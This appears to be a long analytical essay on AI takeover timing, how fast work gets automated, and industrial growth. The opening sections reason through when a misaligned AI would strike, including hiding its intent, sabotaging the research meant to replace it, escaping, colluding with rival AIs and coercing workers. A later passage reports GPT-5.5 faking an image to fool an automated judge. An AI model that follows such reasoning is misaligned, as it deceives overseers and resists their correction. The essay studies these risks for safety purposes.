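An AI that waits can improve its odds by building robots, collecting knowledge and placing itself in more institutions. It also risks losing the chance altogether. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning now and would have a 95% chance after two more years. Each month there is some risk that people discover, retrain or replace it first:

| Monthly risk | Chance of lasting two years | Overall chance of winning if it waits |
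|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 93% |
| 1% | 79% | 75% |
| 2% | 62% | 58% |
| 5% | 29% | 28% |

If the risk of discovery is about 1.9% a month, waiting and acting at once are equally likely to succeed. At any higher risk, the AI does better to act at once. Waiting looks better if the AI could still attempt a takeover when people start to suspect it. If half of all discoveries left it time to act with its original 60% chance of success, waiting at a risk of 2% a month would succeed about 70% of the time. All of these inputs are invented, and a real AI would have to guess them too. It might also prefer not to attempt a takeover if it could get most of what it wanted by working for people.

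In *AI 2027*, the risk that people will stop the AI is high before December 2027 and very low afterwards. If two of the six committee members who voted to keep Agent-4 had voted the other way, OpenBrain might have shelved it. Agent-4 still does not escape, and Lifland explained why on the AXRP podcast. An escaped AI would have far fewer chips than the AIs still inside the leading companies and would soon fall behind them. The more widely it spread, the more likely people would be to notice and unite against it. An AI that stayed could hope to direct the company and then the government.

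The risk of being replaced is a stronger reason to act early. Companies keep training new models, and a misaligned AI cannot assume that the next one will share its goals. Agent-4 deals with this by holding back some of the research that would replace it and then designing Agent-5 to serve it. Lifland thought an early escape would make most sense for an AI that could not do this and expected to lose out either way, so it might try even with poor odds. A powerful AI therefore has less reason to act early if it can control how its successors turn out.

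Rival AIs could also give a misaligned AI a reason to act sooner. Another company's AI that was loyal to people might expose it or help to find it and stop it. A rival with hostile goals of its own might take over first. In *AI 2027* the American and Chinese AIs avoid a race by making a secret bargain, which the shared AI of 2029 carries out. Two AIs that could not verify each other's promises might both act sooner than they wanted to. Lifland thought that misaligned AIs from different companies could probably cooperate, but he was unsure.

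A slowdown imposed by people would also threaten a waiting AI. If people were about to install much better monitoring, or to stop building robots, the AI's chance of winning would be about to fall, and it would have reason to act first. Steps people took to keep control could therefore prompt an earlier attempt, so the safest time for a slowdown is before AI has a serious chance of winning. However, an AI that acted early for this reason would have fewer robots than it wanted, and people would be more likely to beat it.

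Waiting has other, smaller downsides. The expansion of the universe puts a few more galaxies out of reach every year. Lifland considers this loss far too small to matter next to the rest of what the AI could gain, though some people argue that it would make an AI with cosmic ambitions hurry. He also mentioned rare events such as a solar flare or an asteroid. An AI that wanted results within months might not wait, and nobody knows how patient a misaligned AI would be.

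If an AI has reason to wait before taking over, its good behaviour in the meantime is weak evidence that it is loyal. In *AI 2027*, people trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery, although an AI waiting to take over would behave as well as a loyal one. Cotra suggests looking for steps towards self-sufficiency, since an AI that meant to take over would eventually need it. This works best against an AI acting in secret. It would reveal very little in *AI 2027*, because both governments want the robots and approve the factories.

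### Taking control while people keep working

Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over and keep power while it still depended on people for important physical tasks. AI would then become able to take over, take control, become self-sufficient and, possibly, cause human extinction, in that order. *AI 2027* fits this pattern, since Agent-5 has effective control in 2028 while people are still building its factories.

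Secrecy helps the AI a great deal. The workers believe they are earning good money from a national project, so they have no reason to strike. An AI that seized power openly would have to offer rewards or make threats. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland described a version from another published scenario, in which the AI releases a disease for which it already has vaccines and gives them only to countries that agree to help.

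Ruling openly over unwilling workers would be risky for an AI that still needed them. People who maintain a power station can sabotage it, and an AI watching through cameras in their glasses might not be able to tell sabotage from an honest mistake. But workers who shut off the electricity would also hurt their own families, who would depend on it. An AI with some robots could use them to protect the most important sites and give people the jobs where sabotage would do the least damage.

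Dependence on human labour might protect only a small part of humanity. If AI needed 80 million workers, that would be about 1% of the world's population. It would also need more people to feed those workers, provide their medical care and train their replacements. Killing most people quickly would also disrupt the supply chains that kept the AI running. The more the AI relied on the ordinary economy, the more reason it would have to leave it alone, and the less people might notice that anything had changed.

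A self-sufficient AI would no longer need people, but it would still need a motive to kill them. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, and said that many of his co-authors' estimates were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He thinks keeping people alive would take few resources, even if the AI moved them all to Antarctica while it industrialised the rest of the planet. It might keep them alive because it cared about them very slightly, or as part of an acausal trade (a kind of cooperation without communication) with distant aliens who cared about humans.

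Filan raised another reason, which he credited to a previous guest, Guive Assadi. If many AIs trade with each other under human property law, they may not want to kill people and take their belongings, because better AIs might later do the same to them. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so AIs would not always have to fear better successors. The argument also requires many AIs that need each other's cooperation, and in *AI 2027* only one is left by 2030.

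## Why automatable work is not automated at once

How long a waiting AI would need people depends partly on how fast machines take over work they can already do. Kokotajlo gave three reasons to expect a gap between (b), when AI and robots could do 99% of 2023 tasks, and (c), when they actually do them. There may be too few AI chips to replace every worker, some jobs may persist after machines could do them, and physical tasks need robots that nobody has built yet. A law that requires a human signature could preserve some jobs even after factories have made enough chips and robots, for as long as people want to keep the law.

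### A day or a decade

Kokotajlo thought that AI research inside a laboratory would go from automatable to automated in about a day. The company already has the model, the work happens on its own computers, and no customer has to agree. The company would also have plenty of AI workers. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI alone could run millions of them, and that the leading AI companies together employ roughly 10,000 people.

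A day still seems too short, because managers would want to check that the AI's research was as good as it looked, and a company that feared sabotage would have reason to go slowly. But even a few months would be very fast, and researchers at AI companies adopt new tools quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month, as valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

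Richard121, a commenter under the LessWrong dialogue, thought the gap would be roughly a decade for business. He or she gave the example of conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a home from seller to buyer. This work consists almost entirely of handling information, but a law firm that automates its part still has to wait for the mortgage lender, the other side's lawyers and the offices that keep the land records. Somebody also has to be liable if the seller turns out not to own the house. No single law firm can redesign this whole process, whereas an AI company controls nearly every step of its own research.

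One reply to Richard121 was that much of the shift would happen before the threshold. AI will be able to do some tasks years before it can do 99% of them, so employers can start early. If tasks became automatable at a steady rate over ten years, and employers automated each one five years after that became possible, machines would already be doing about half of the work when (b) arrived. But (c) would still come five years after (b), because employers would take five years to automate the last tasks too.

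The reply is much weaker if progress is sudden. If nearly all tasks became automatable within a month, as they might in Kokotajlo's order, employers would have almost no time to automate anything beforehand. Nearly the whole transition would then come after (b), unless the new AI also helped employers adopt it much faster.

### How many workers the chips could replace

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, distinguishes the share of tasks that AI can do from the number of "digital workers" available to do them. A society could have AI that can do any job but too few chips to run it in every job.

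Denain and colleagues began with the computing power that OpenAI used to run its models in 2025. They put it at about 480,000 H100-equivalents, a unit equal to one of Nvidia's H100 chips. From this figure and the number of messages that ChatGPT handles, they estimated that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. They then used two methods to work out how many tokens equal a day of human work:

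- **Thinking speed.** People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. OpenAI could then run about 80 million workers.
- **Completed tasks.** GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a working day. OpenAI could then run 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Combining the methods gave a median estimate of 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers falls within this range. The 7 million could not fill 7 million jobs, because they can do only the tasks that AI has already mastered. A third method divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's chips would support only about 100,000 workers.

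The median works out at about 15 workers per chip. caseymilkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that one H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks that AI can already do. At that rate, a chip running day and night would replace six people who each work eight hours a day.

The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If each H100-equivalent ran 15 AI workers, there would be about 220 million AI workers. Roughly 3.5 billion people have jobs, about 16 times as many.

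The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI found. If the total stock grows at the same rate, the time needed to match the human workforce, counting from January 2026, is as follows:

| Basis of the estimate | Workers per chip | Workers on 15 million chips | Years at 2.5-fold growth | Years at 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and colleagues, upper end | 625 | 9.4 billion | 0 | 0 |
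| Denain and colleagues, median | 15 | 220 million | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| caseymilkweed | 6 | 90 million | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Denain and colleagues, lower end | 0.8 | 13 million | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| Comparison with the brain | 0.2 | 3 million | 7.7 | 4.6 |

The last column reflects a separate finding by Epoch AI that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

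The range is very wide, mostly because of one input, the amount of computation that equals a day of human work. Changing it moves the date by nearly eight years. If the stock only doubled each year, the median estimate would rise from three years to four. The median would also rise by about one year if companies kept 56% of their chips for training and experiments, as Denain and colleagues estimated for OpenAI.

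Better software could shorten all of these times. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. But the first AI able to do nearly every job might be much larger than GPT-5 and use more computation on each task, so each chip might run fewer copies.

The estimates also assume that every AI chip in the world would be available for this work. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a ninth of the world's stock, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. At 15 workers per chip, with 44% of the chips running models, it could have run about 11 million workers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. One of its methods is to calculate how many AI workers the industry's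 revenue of about $90 billion a year would pay for, which is closer to measuring what customers buy than what the chips could do.

A shortage of chips matters most if AI becomes able to do everything soon. If that had happened in January 2026, the median estimate implies that employers would have waited about three years for enough chips. If it happens in 2030, there might already be enough, although the comparison with the brain still implies a wait of several years.

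If chips were scarce, they would go to the work that pays best. Denain and colleagues compared the $50 to $100 that a software engineer might earn for an hour's debugging with the $1 to $10 that GPT-5 would cost for the same task. If AI workers were scarce, their owners could charge engineering firms much more than $10, and would have little reason to rent them to an employer who paid people $5 an hour. People might therefore keep doing badly paid office work for years after AI could do it.

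### Jobs that persist

Even with unlimited chips, employers might keep people in jobs that machines could do. The law may require a qualified person, a union may have negotiated limits on automation, or people may prefer a human teacher or priest. Workers who lose other jobs may also accept lower pay for the work that remains, which makes replacing them less worthwhile.

These exceptions could prevent (c) from ever happening, since people would only have to keep 2% of the tasks of 2023 for themselves. An economy could depend on AI for almost everything and still not reach (c), for example because people preferred human waiters.

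People also use AI for much less than it can do. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes OpenAI research on workers whose jobs are most vulnerable to automation, such as bookkeepers and data-entry staff. These workers used AI for three times the share of relevant tasks that less exposed workers did, but still for far fewer tasks than AI could in theory have handled. OpenAI has a commercial interest in both findings, since they suggest that its products are useful, that it could sell more of them, and that mass unemployment need not follow.

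Epoch AI found that one in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI instead of to other people. Such delegation is closer to replacing workers than ordinary AI use is, but the tasks could be small.

The effects on the wider economy were still hard to see. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 12 measures that might show AI transforming the economy, and as of May 2026 seven showed no evidence of it. The report also found that employment trends in different occupations were correlated with the use of AI to automate work, but not with its use to assist workers.

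A large speedup on one task can also lead to a much smaller increase in finished output. A software company has to decide what to build, write the code, test it and persuade people to use it. If coding is a third of the work behind a release, and AI makes it three times as fast without speeding up anything else, the company can release only about 29% more software. AI would have to take over the other stages too before firms could do without human workers.

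### Whole remote projects

Slow adoption explains the gap only if AI can already do the work, and AI usually can't yet complete a whole remote project to a professional standard. The Remote Labor Index tests this with 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project is 11.5 hours of work for $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and they count the project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good.

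When the index was launched, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 automated 8.3% and GPT-5.5 automated 6.3%. These tests came before Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the improvement came from better tools, including a second AI that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

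The longer projects were no harder for AI than the shorter ones. Models took minutes to finish some work that would take a person hours, but they failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music. If the tasks that AI can't do are scattered across many occupations, most employers will need to keep someone to do them, even when AI does most of the work.

Employers would also need people to check the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, for which its scores matched those of human evaluators. For GPT-5.5, however, the judge gave a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the true figure. On one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was malformed. The judge could not reliably operate the software needed to detect such flaws. A client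 who automated both the design and the checking might therefore pay for a lot of bad work.

At a success rate of 15.8%, trying the AI first might not save money. The average project cost $633, so a client who sent every project to Fable 5 and gave the failures to a freelancer would save about $100 of human work per project on average. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, though it did not always spend all of it. The client would save more by sending the AI only the projects it was likely to do well, but would have to identify those in advance.

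The index also leaves out projects that involve physical labour or direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do all the work of a digital profession. A freelancer, for example, also has to find clients, work out what they want and respond when they change their minds.

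Tasks from inside an organisation include more of that context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards that Epoch expects of its staff. That is much higher than the 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, but Epoch's test gives credit for meeting part of a scoring rubric, whereas the index gives none for a project that falls just short. Someone would still have to finish work that met only two-thirds of the requirements.

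Employers may also find new work for people as AI takes over their old work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Work that nobody did in 2023 would not delay (c), however much of it there was.

### Physical work

Robots lag further behind. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots running its π0.5 model in homes that were not in the training data. They could do chores such as putting dishes in a sink and tidying a bedroom, but the company acknowledged that the model often made mistakes. Robots have had more than a year to improve since then, but tidying an unfamiliar bedroom is far easier than repairing an unfamiliar boiler, where a mistake could flood the house or kill someone.

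Small error rates also compound in physical work. If a job takes 30 separate actions and a robot gets each right 98% of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake about 55% of the time. The robot might notice and correct some errors, as people do. If it can't, an employer has to send a person along, and may then find it cheaper to let the person do the job.

A few reliable robots of each kind could make these tasks automatable, but factories would have to make hundreds of millions of robots to replace the world's cleaners, builders and farm workers. The robots would also need computing power. For physical work, the gap between (b) and (c) therefore depends mostly on how fast robot production can grow.

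### Whether a takeover would speed up automation

AI systems that controlled the world could ignore licensing rules and union contracts. They could also order every organisation involved in a house sale to use the same software, or move chips from entertainment to running factories. If law, custom and bargaining were the main obstacles, a takeover might shorten a ten-year delay to one or two years. It would help much less if chips and robots were scarce, because new factories would take time to build even if the AI systems gave them priority over everything else.

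Violence could easily lengthen the gap. The forecast that chip capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year depends on mines, power stations and chip factories that people run. If an AI killed those people before it had enough robots to replace them, or if a war destroyed the factories, production could stop with only a fraction of the necessary chips installed. The median estimate is that in January 2026 the world had a sixteenth of the chips needed to replace every worker. Without new chips, that fraction would shrink as the existing ones wore out. The AI might also have to use its few robots for repairs rather than to build more robots.

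An AI that killed everyone would not have to replace every worker, however. It would have no use for hairdressers, primary schools or most farms, so it could manage with a much smaller workforce. Many of the tasks of 2023 would no longer be done at all, so (c) might never literally happen. Stein-Perlman's sequence, in which everyone dies before 99% automation, makes sense only if tasks that have disappeared count as automated, or if (c) means that machines do nearly all the work that remains.

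A takeover would speed up automation most if the AI kept people at work while it removed the obstacles. People would keep running the mines and chip factories, and the AI would replace them as robots arrived. This is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*. An AI that seized power openly and faced strikes and sabotage might automate the economy more slowly than one that left existing laws in place and persuaded people to change them.

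## How fast an automated industry could grow

Replacing the world's workers would take an enormous number of machines, whoever was in charge. Once robots can do every job in robot factories, and in the mines and power stations that supply them, a shortage of workers no longer limits how many robots can be built. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how industry might then grow. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

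### Why industry would start later

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to speed up only after the burst in AI research, because physical work is more varied than AI research and data on it are expensive to gather.

They expect physical growth to be slower at first, too. By their estimate, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months for software, which would widen the gap. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

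If AI needed machines under its own control to overpower humanity, the date of a takeover would depend on how fast factories could build them. Davidson and Hadshar think many routes to an AI takeover would require such machines.

### People directed by AI

The first of their three stages needs no new robots. As in *AI 2027*, AI directs human workers through their phones. It also reorganises their factories and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

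| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers move to physical work after AI takes their jobs |

The product is 12, which they round to 10. This probably counts some gains twice, since top firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. The threefold gain from better organisation also looks high compared with figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close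 only about a third of such a gap, because the rest comes from things like location, pricing and measurement error. If better organisation added 20% instead of 200%, the product would be about five.

Extra workers also need equipment. A clothing factory that doubles its workforce can add a night shift, but after that it needs more sewing machines. A tenfold rise in output would therefore require a lot of new equipment, materials and electricity, and the first stage could take years.

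During this stage, AI would do most of the thinking, and more people than before might do manual work. Industry could then grow several times larger while the world was still far from near-full automation.

### Robot factories

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the manual workers. The factories only need to be able to make, between them, every part of every machine they contain, so no single robot has to copy itself. The number of robots in the world last took about six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling in this stage would take about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

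This figure comes from two methods. One compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. The value US manufacturing adds each year is a little under half the value of its buildings and equipment, so the sector would need about two years to reproduce them. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

The other estimate starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night, replacing six people who earn $40,000 a year each. It would earn back its price in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a manufacturer normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, and robot numbers double every year, the robots have to earn back that cost about ten times as fast. Building a factory in weeks instead of a year or two would also cost far more, if it is possible at all. These costs lengthen the estimate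 to one or two years, and savings on human engineers and managers reduce it to about one year.

The note's appendix concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", so the one-year figure is at the optimistic end of its range. Economic models also commonly include a cost of hurrying. Epoch AI's GATE, for example, has adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to invest quickly than to spread the same investment over a longer time.

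### Reproducing the whole economy

Binder's method covers all the industries that robot factories depend on. It uses input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. *The Development of BEA's Input-Output Framework* (Tekle-Haimanot, 2020) describes the American version, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes as a "make" table and a "use" table. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input–output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points.

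Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines, of which 50 make steel and 50 build more machines. Each steelmaking machine produces 10 tonnes a year, for a total of 500 tonnes. Each of the other 50 builds two machines a year from 5 tonnes of steel apiece, so together they use all the steel to build 100 new machines. The economy doubles in a year. But if every machine needed a human operator, the new ones would stand idle until 100 more people were available to run them.

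Now suppose each new machine needs a robot operator, which takes a tenth as much steel and machine time to build as the machine. The economy can add 91 machines with their robots in the first year, instead of 100 machines without robots. Building the robots slows growth only a little because most of the steel and machine time still goes into the machines.

Binder does the same calculation for about 400 industries. In symbols, the economy has to satisfy

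x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry, Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The highest g that any mix of industries can sustain is the speed limit. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds the costs and delays one at a time and gets these doubling times:

| Included in the calculation | Equipment used as it is today | Equipment used around the clock |
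|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| + robots and computer chips | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| + costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| + delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| + consumption by people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Across 16 rich countries, including the United States, doubling times with free labour range from 1.0 to 1.8 years. But doubling every year requires the owners to reinvest nearly everything. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that competition would push them to do so. If one of two equal countries reinvested all its output and the other only half, the first would be producing about twice as much as the second within two years.

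### A robot that pays for itself in six weeks

Binder also gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. It does $5,040 worth of work in a 168-hour week, so it earns back its price in just under six weeks. This calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and the computing power that controls the robot. If the robot worked at half a person's speed and spent a quarter of its time charging or under repair, it would take about 16 weeks to earn back its price.

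Robots could not double in number every six weeks, though, because the mines, power stations and factories that support them would have to double too. An hour of labour would also be worth less than $30 once robots were common. The example shows why investors would rush to buy robots, but it is a poor guide to how fast the economy could grow.

In Binder's own tables, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 with today's working patterns. The article understates this effect when it claims that such a rise would not change the growth rate significantly. Growth would still be very fast, but ten doublings would take 21 years instead of 12.

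Chips could also limit growth in a way that the tables don't show. In the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that the most advanced chips might slow the growth of everything else, perhaps after a few doublings, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder doubted this, since chips are a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, but he had not looked into it in detail. A table with 400 industries averages over thousands of products, so it cannot show whether growth depends on one kind of machine that only a few factories can make.

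### From today's economy to a fast-growing one

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow at its maximum rate. The two-industry example is also unbalanced if 80 of the 100 machines start in the steelworks. The other 20 can build only 40 machines in the first year, leaving 600 tonnes of steel unused. If the owners put all 40 in the machine works, it can build 120 in the second year. The owners can't balance the two industries and start doubling output every year until those 120 are built.

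In Binder's model of the real transition, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so low. Energy, the tightest constraint, takes around four years to double. If equipment runs around the clock and construction has no delays, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The model starts when machines can do all the work, roughly at milestone (b). The transition might be shorter if companies had already built many robots by then, or longer if investors hesitated.

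That would leave several years between (b) and (c) in most of the physical economy, even with no legal obstacles. The United States alone would take most of a decade after full automation became possible to reach the hundreds of millions of robots needed to replace the world's manual workers.

### Delays, minerals and laws

A new factory produces nothing until it has been built and tested. Binder uses a simple formula to show why this delay matters more the faster an economy grows. An economy that would grow at rate a without delays grows at the rate g that satisfies g = a × e^(−gL) when new equipment takes L years to come into use. A delay of six months lengthens a doubling time of 10 months to 14, and one of 4 months to 7. Delays limit how short the later doublings can get more than they prevent the first ones.

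Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one or two years. Robots could work through the night, and AI could plan the deliveries. But concrete would still need time to set, and a chip factory would still need a long period of adjustment before most of its chips worked.

Scarce minerals would slow the early doublings only slightly, mainly because mining is only about 1% of output. Binder estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. With the extra equipment for other ores, that would lengthen the doubling time by little more than a week. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. The economy would then have to run on other energy sources. With solar panels or nuclear power at expected 2030 costs,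 it would double about every year and a half.

These estimates are less reassuring for a thousandfold expansion. In an economy ten times as large as today's, copper miners would already be close to the point where ore no longer contains separate grains of copper minerals and extraction could take a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, but nobody has tested substitutes for every scarce material on that scale.

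Governments could also forbid such growth. Binder doubts that they could do so for long, because a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer and better armed than its neighbours. A two-year head start would mean four times the output. Even a small exception to a ban might be enough to allow rapid growth. In a simplified version of his model, a separate robot economy doubles total output in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into it, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%.

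However, the separate economy has to be able to buy chips and machinery. Only a few countries make the most advanced chips, so if those countries enforced a ban, it could be far more effective than one covering ten times as many people. It would do little against an AI that had already taken control of those countries.

Consumer demand might not keep up with such fast growth. Binder estimates that raising everyone to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only three or four doublings. After that, demand would have to come from something like an arms race, or from AI systems with projects of their own. Growth could therefore be faster after a takeover than if people stayed in charge and decided they had enough.

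### Better methods and learning

The calculations so far assume today's production methods, many of which would make little sense if labour were nearly free. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or drivers' cabs. Owners would also choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because an economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in the 30 years that a durable machine might last. Some older methods would become attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less equipment per tonne. Binder estimates that with changes like these, and no new inventions, the doubling time would be four to eight months.

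Learning would speed up growth further, because manufacturers usually learn to make products more cheaply as they produce more of them. If robots and the rest of the equipment cost half as much to make, the same factories could produce twice as much new equipment, so the doubling time would halve.

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on how many times total robot production has to double before costs halve, but they think one to five times is likely. The figure is between one and ten in the chemical and energy industries, and about three for the economy as a whole. Computer chips are an extreme case, with costs halving after only a fifth of a doubling.

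Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and doubling times halve after every three doublings:

| Doublings | Time for each | Total time | Robots relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 year | 3 years | 8 times |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 years | 64 times |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 years | 512 times |
| 10 | 6 weeks | 5.4 years | 1024 times |

If the first doubling took one year and there were no learning, ten doublings would take ten years. If learning halved the doubling time after every five doublings, all ten would take 7.5 years. If it halved the doubling time after every doubling, they would take about two years.

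Six weeks, the length of the fastest doubling, is much less time than anyone has taken to build a large factory. But even if no doubling could take less than six months, all ten would take only 6.5 years, because the early doublings take up most of that time. The total therefore depends more on the length of the first few doublings than on how fast industry eventually grows.

The learning rates are uncertain. When production grows steadily for decades, it is hard to tell whether costs fell because of experience or because of research that would have happened anyway. If research was responsible, ten doublings of production in five years would bring smaller savings than ten doublings in fifty, unless AI did the research correspondingly faster. A comment under *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that more intelligent workers may learn more from each doubling than people have. Every important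 kind of equipment would also have to get cheaper, since any kind that didn't would eventually hold back the rest.

### Manufacturing at the molecular scale

In the third stage, tiny machines assemble products from very small parts. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and Will MacAskill, calls this atomically precise manufacturing. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can take in material faster. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar chose flies and rats because they have brains, so they might resemble machines that can follow complicated instructions. They conclude that robots could eventually double in number in days or weeks.

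The fast breeding of rats and flies shows that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but not that anyone could build a whole economy that does. Rats and flies start with food that other organisms have made, whereas industrial machines have to be made from rock and air.

Making ordinary machines smaller might also speed up growth. A self-described engineer wrote in a comment under *The AI Industrial Explosion* that most industrial processes run about five times faster if everything is five times smaller, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. He roughly estimated that an economy of such machines would double in about five weeks and could then build full-sized ones.

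### What economists' models add

Economists usually call growth explosive if it is about ten times as fast as today's, or about 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Tamay Besiroglu and Erdil, uses this definition. Erdil had doubted in the LessWrong dialogue that energy use could rise a thousandfold within twenty years. At 30% a year, output doubles in 2.6 years, so even the slowest growth in the table of Binder's results is close to explosive.

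Standard theory gives one reason to expect such growth. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce twice as much. As Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains, they can also produce more ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output more than doubles. For much of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas. That loop weakened when people in rich countries began having fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could restart it, because an economy that can build its own workers can turn extra output directly into extra labour.

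In a report, Open Philanthropy considered several objections, including that growth of 30% a year is far outside anything on record. It replied that growth has sped up greatly over the long run, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration. This argument leaves fast growth possible but does not show that it is likely.

The most important objection concerns tasks that machines cannot do. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy whose slowest-improving tasks, its "weak links", limit total output. In their main forecast, growth eventually explodes, but it accelerates so slowly that output is only about 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would otherwise have been.

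Binder answers that people who lose other work could do whatever tasks remain. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. The arithmetic is right if everyone can and will do the remaining task. If only one worker in four could and would, production would grow fivefold, or a little over two doublings. For production to grow a thousandfold, people could be needed for at most one task in 1000, unless they also got much faster at it.

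Binder disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mostly about the starting point. They have machines take over tasks gradually, while he assumes that machines can already do everything that production requires. His results therefore describe what happens after near-full automation but cannot show when it will arrive. He writes that current AI is not close to doing all the work that people can do.

### The buildout in AI 2040

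*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, relies on fast industrial growth even though its subject is a slowdown. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and verify that both comply. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, and the scenario involves "economic growth roughly doubling every year".

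That phrase could mean two things. If output doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years. If the growth *rate* doubled every year, from 3% to 6% and so on, output would be about four times as large after five years, though by then it would be almost doubling each year.

Critics of the scenario doubt that the physical buildout could happen on this schedule. Investors might lose patience before AI earned enough to justify its cost. Shortages of grid connections, memory chips and chip factories could each delay the buildout for years. Robots would have to become reliable enough to build power stations and chip factories, which might depend partly on better AI, and that AI would itself need the new power stations and chips. One critic with long experience of industrial sites said that even folding sheet metal is a very hard problem for machine learning, and that a robotics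 company founded today might not mature until 2040.

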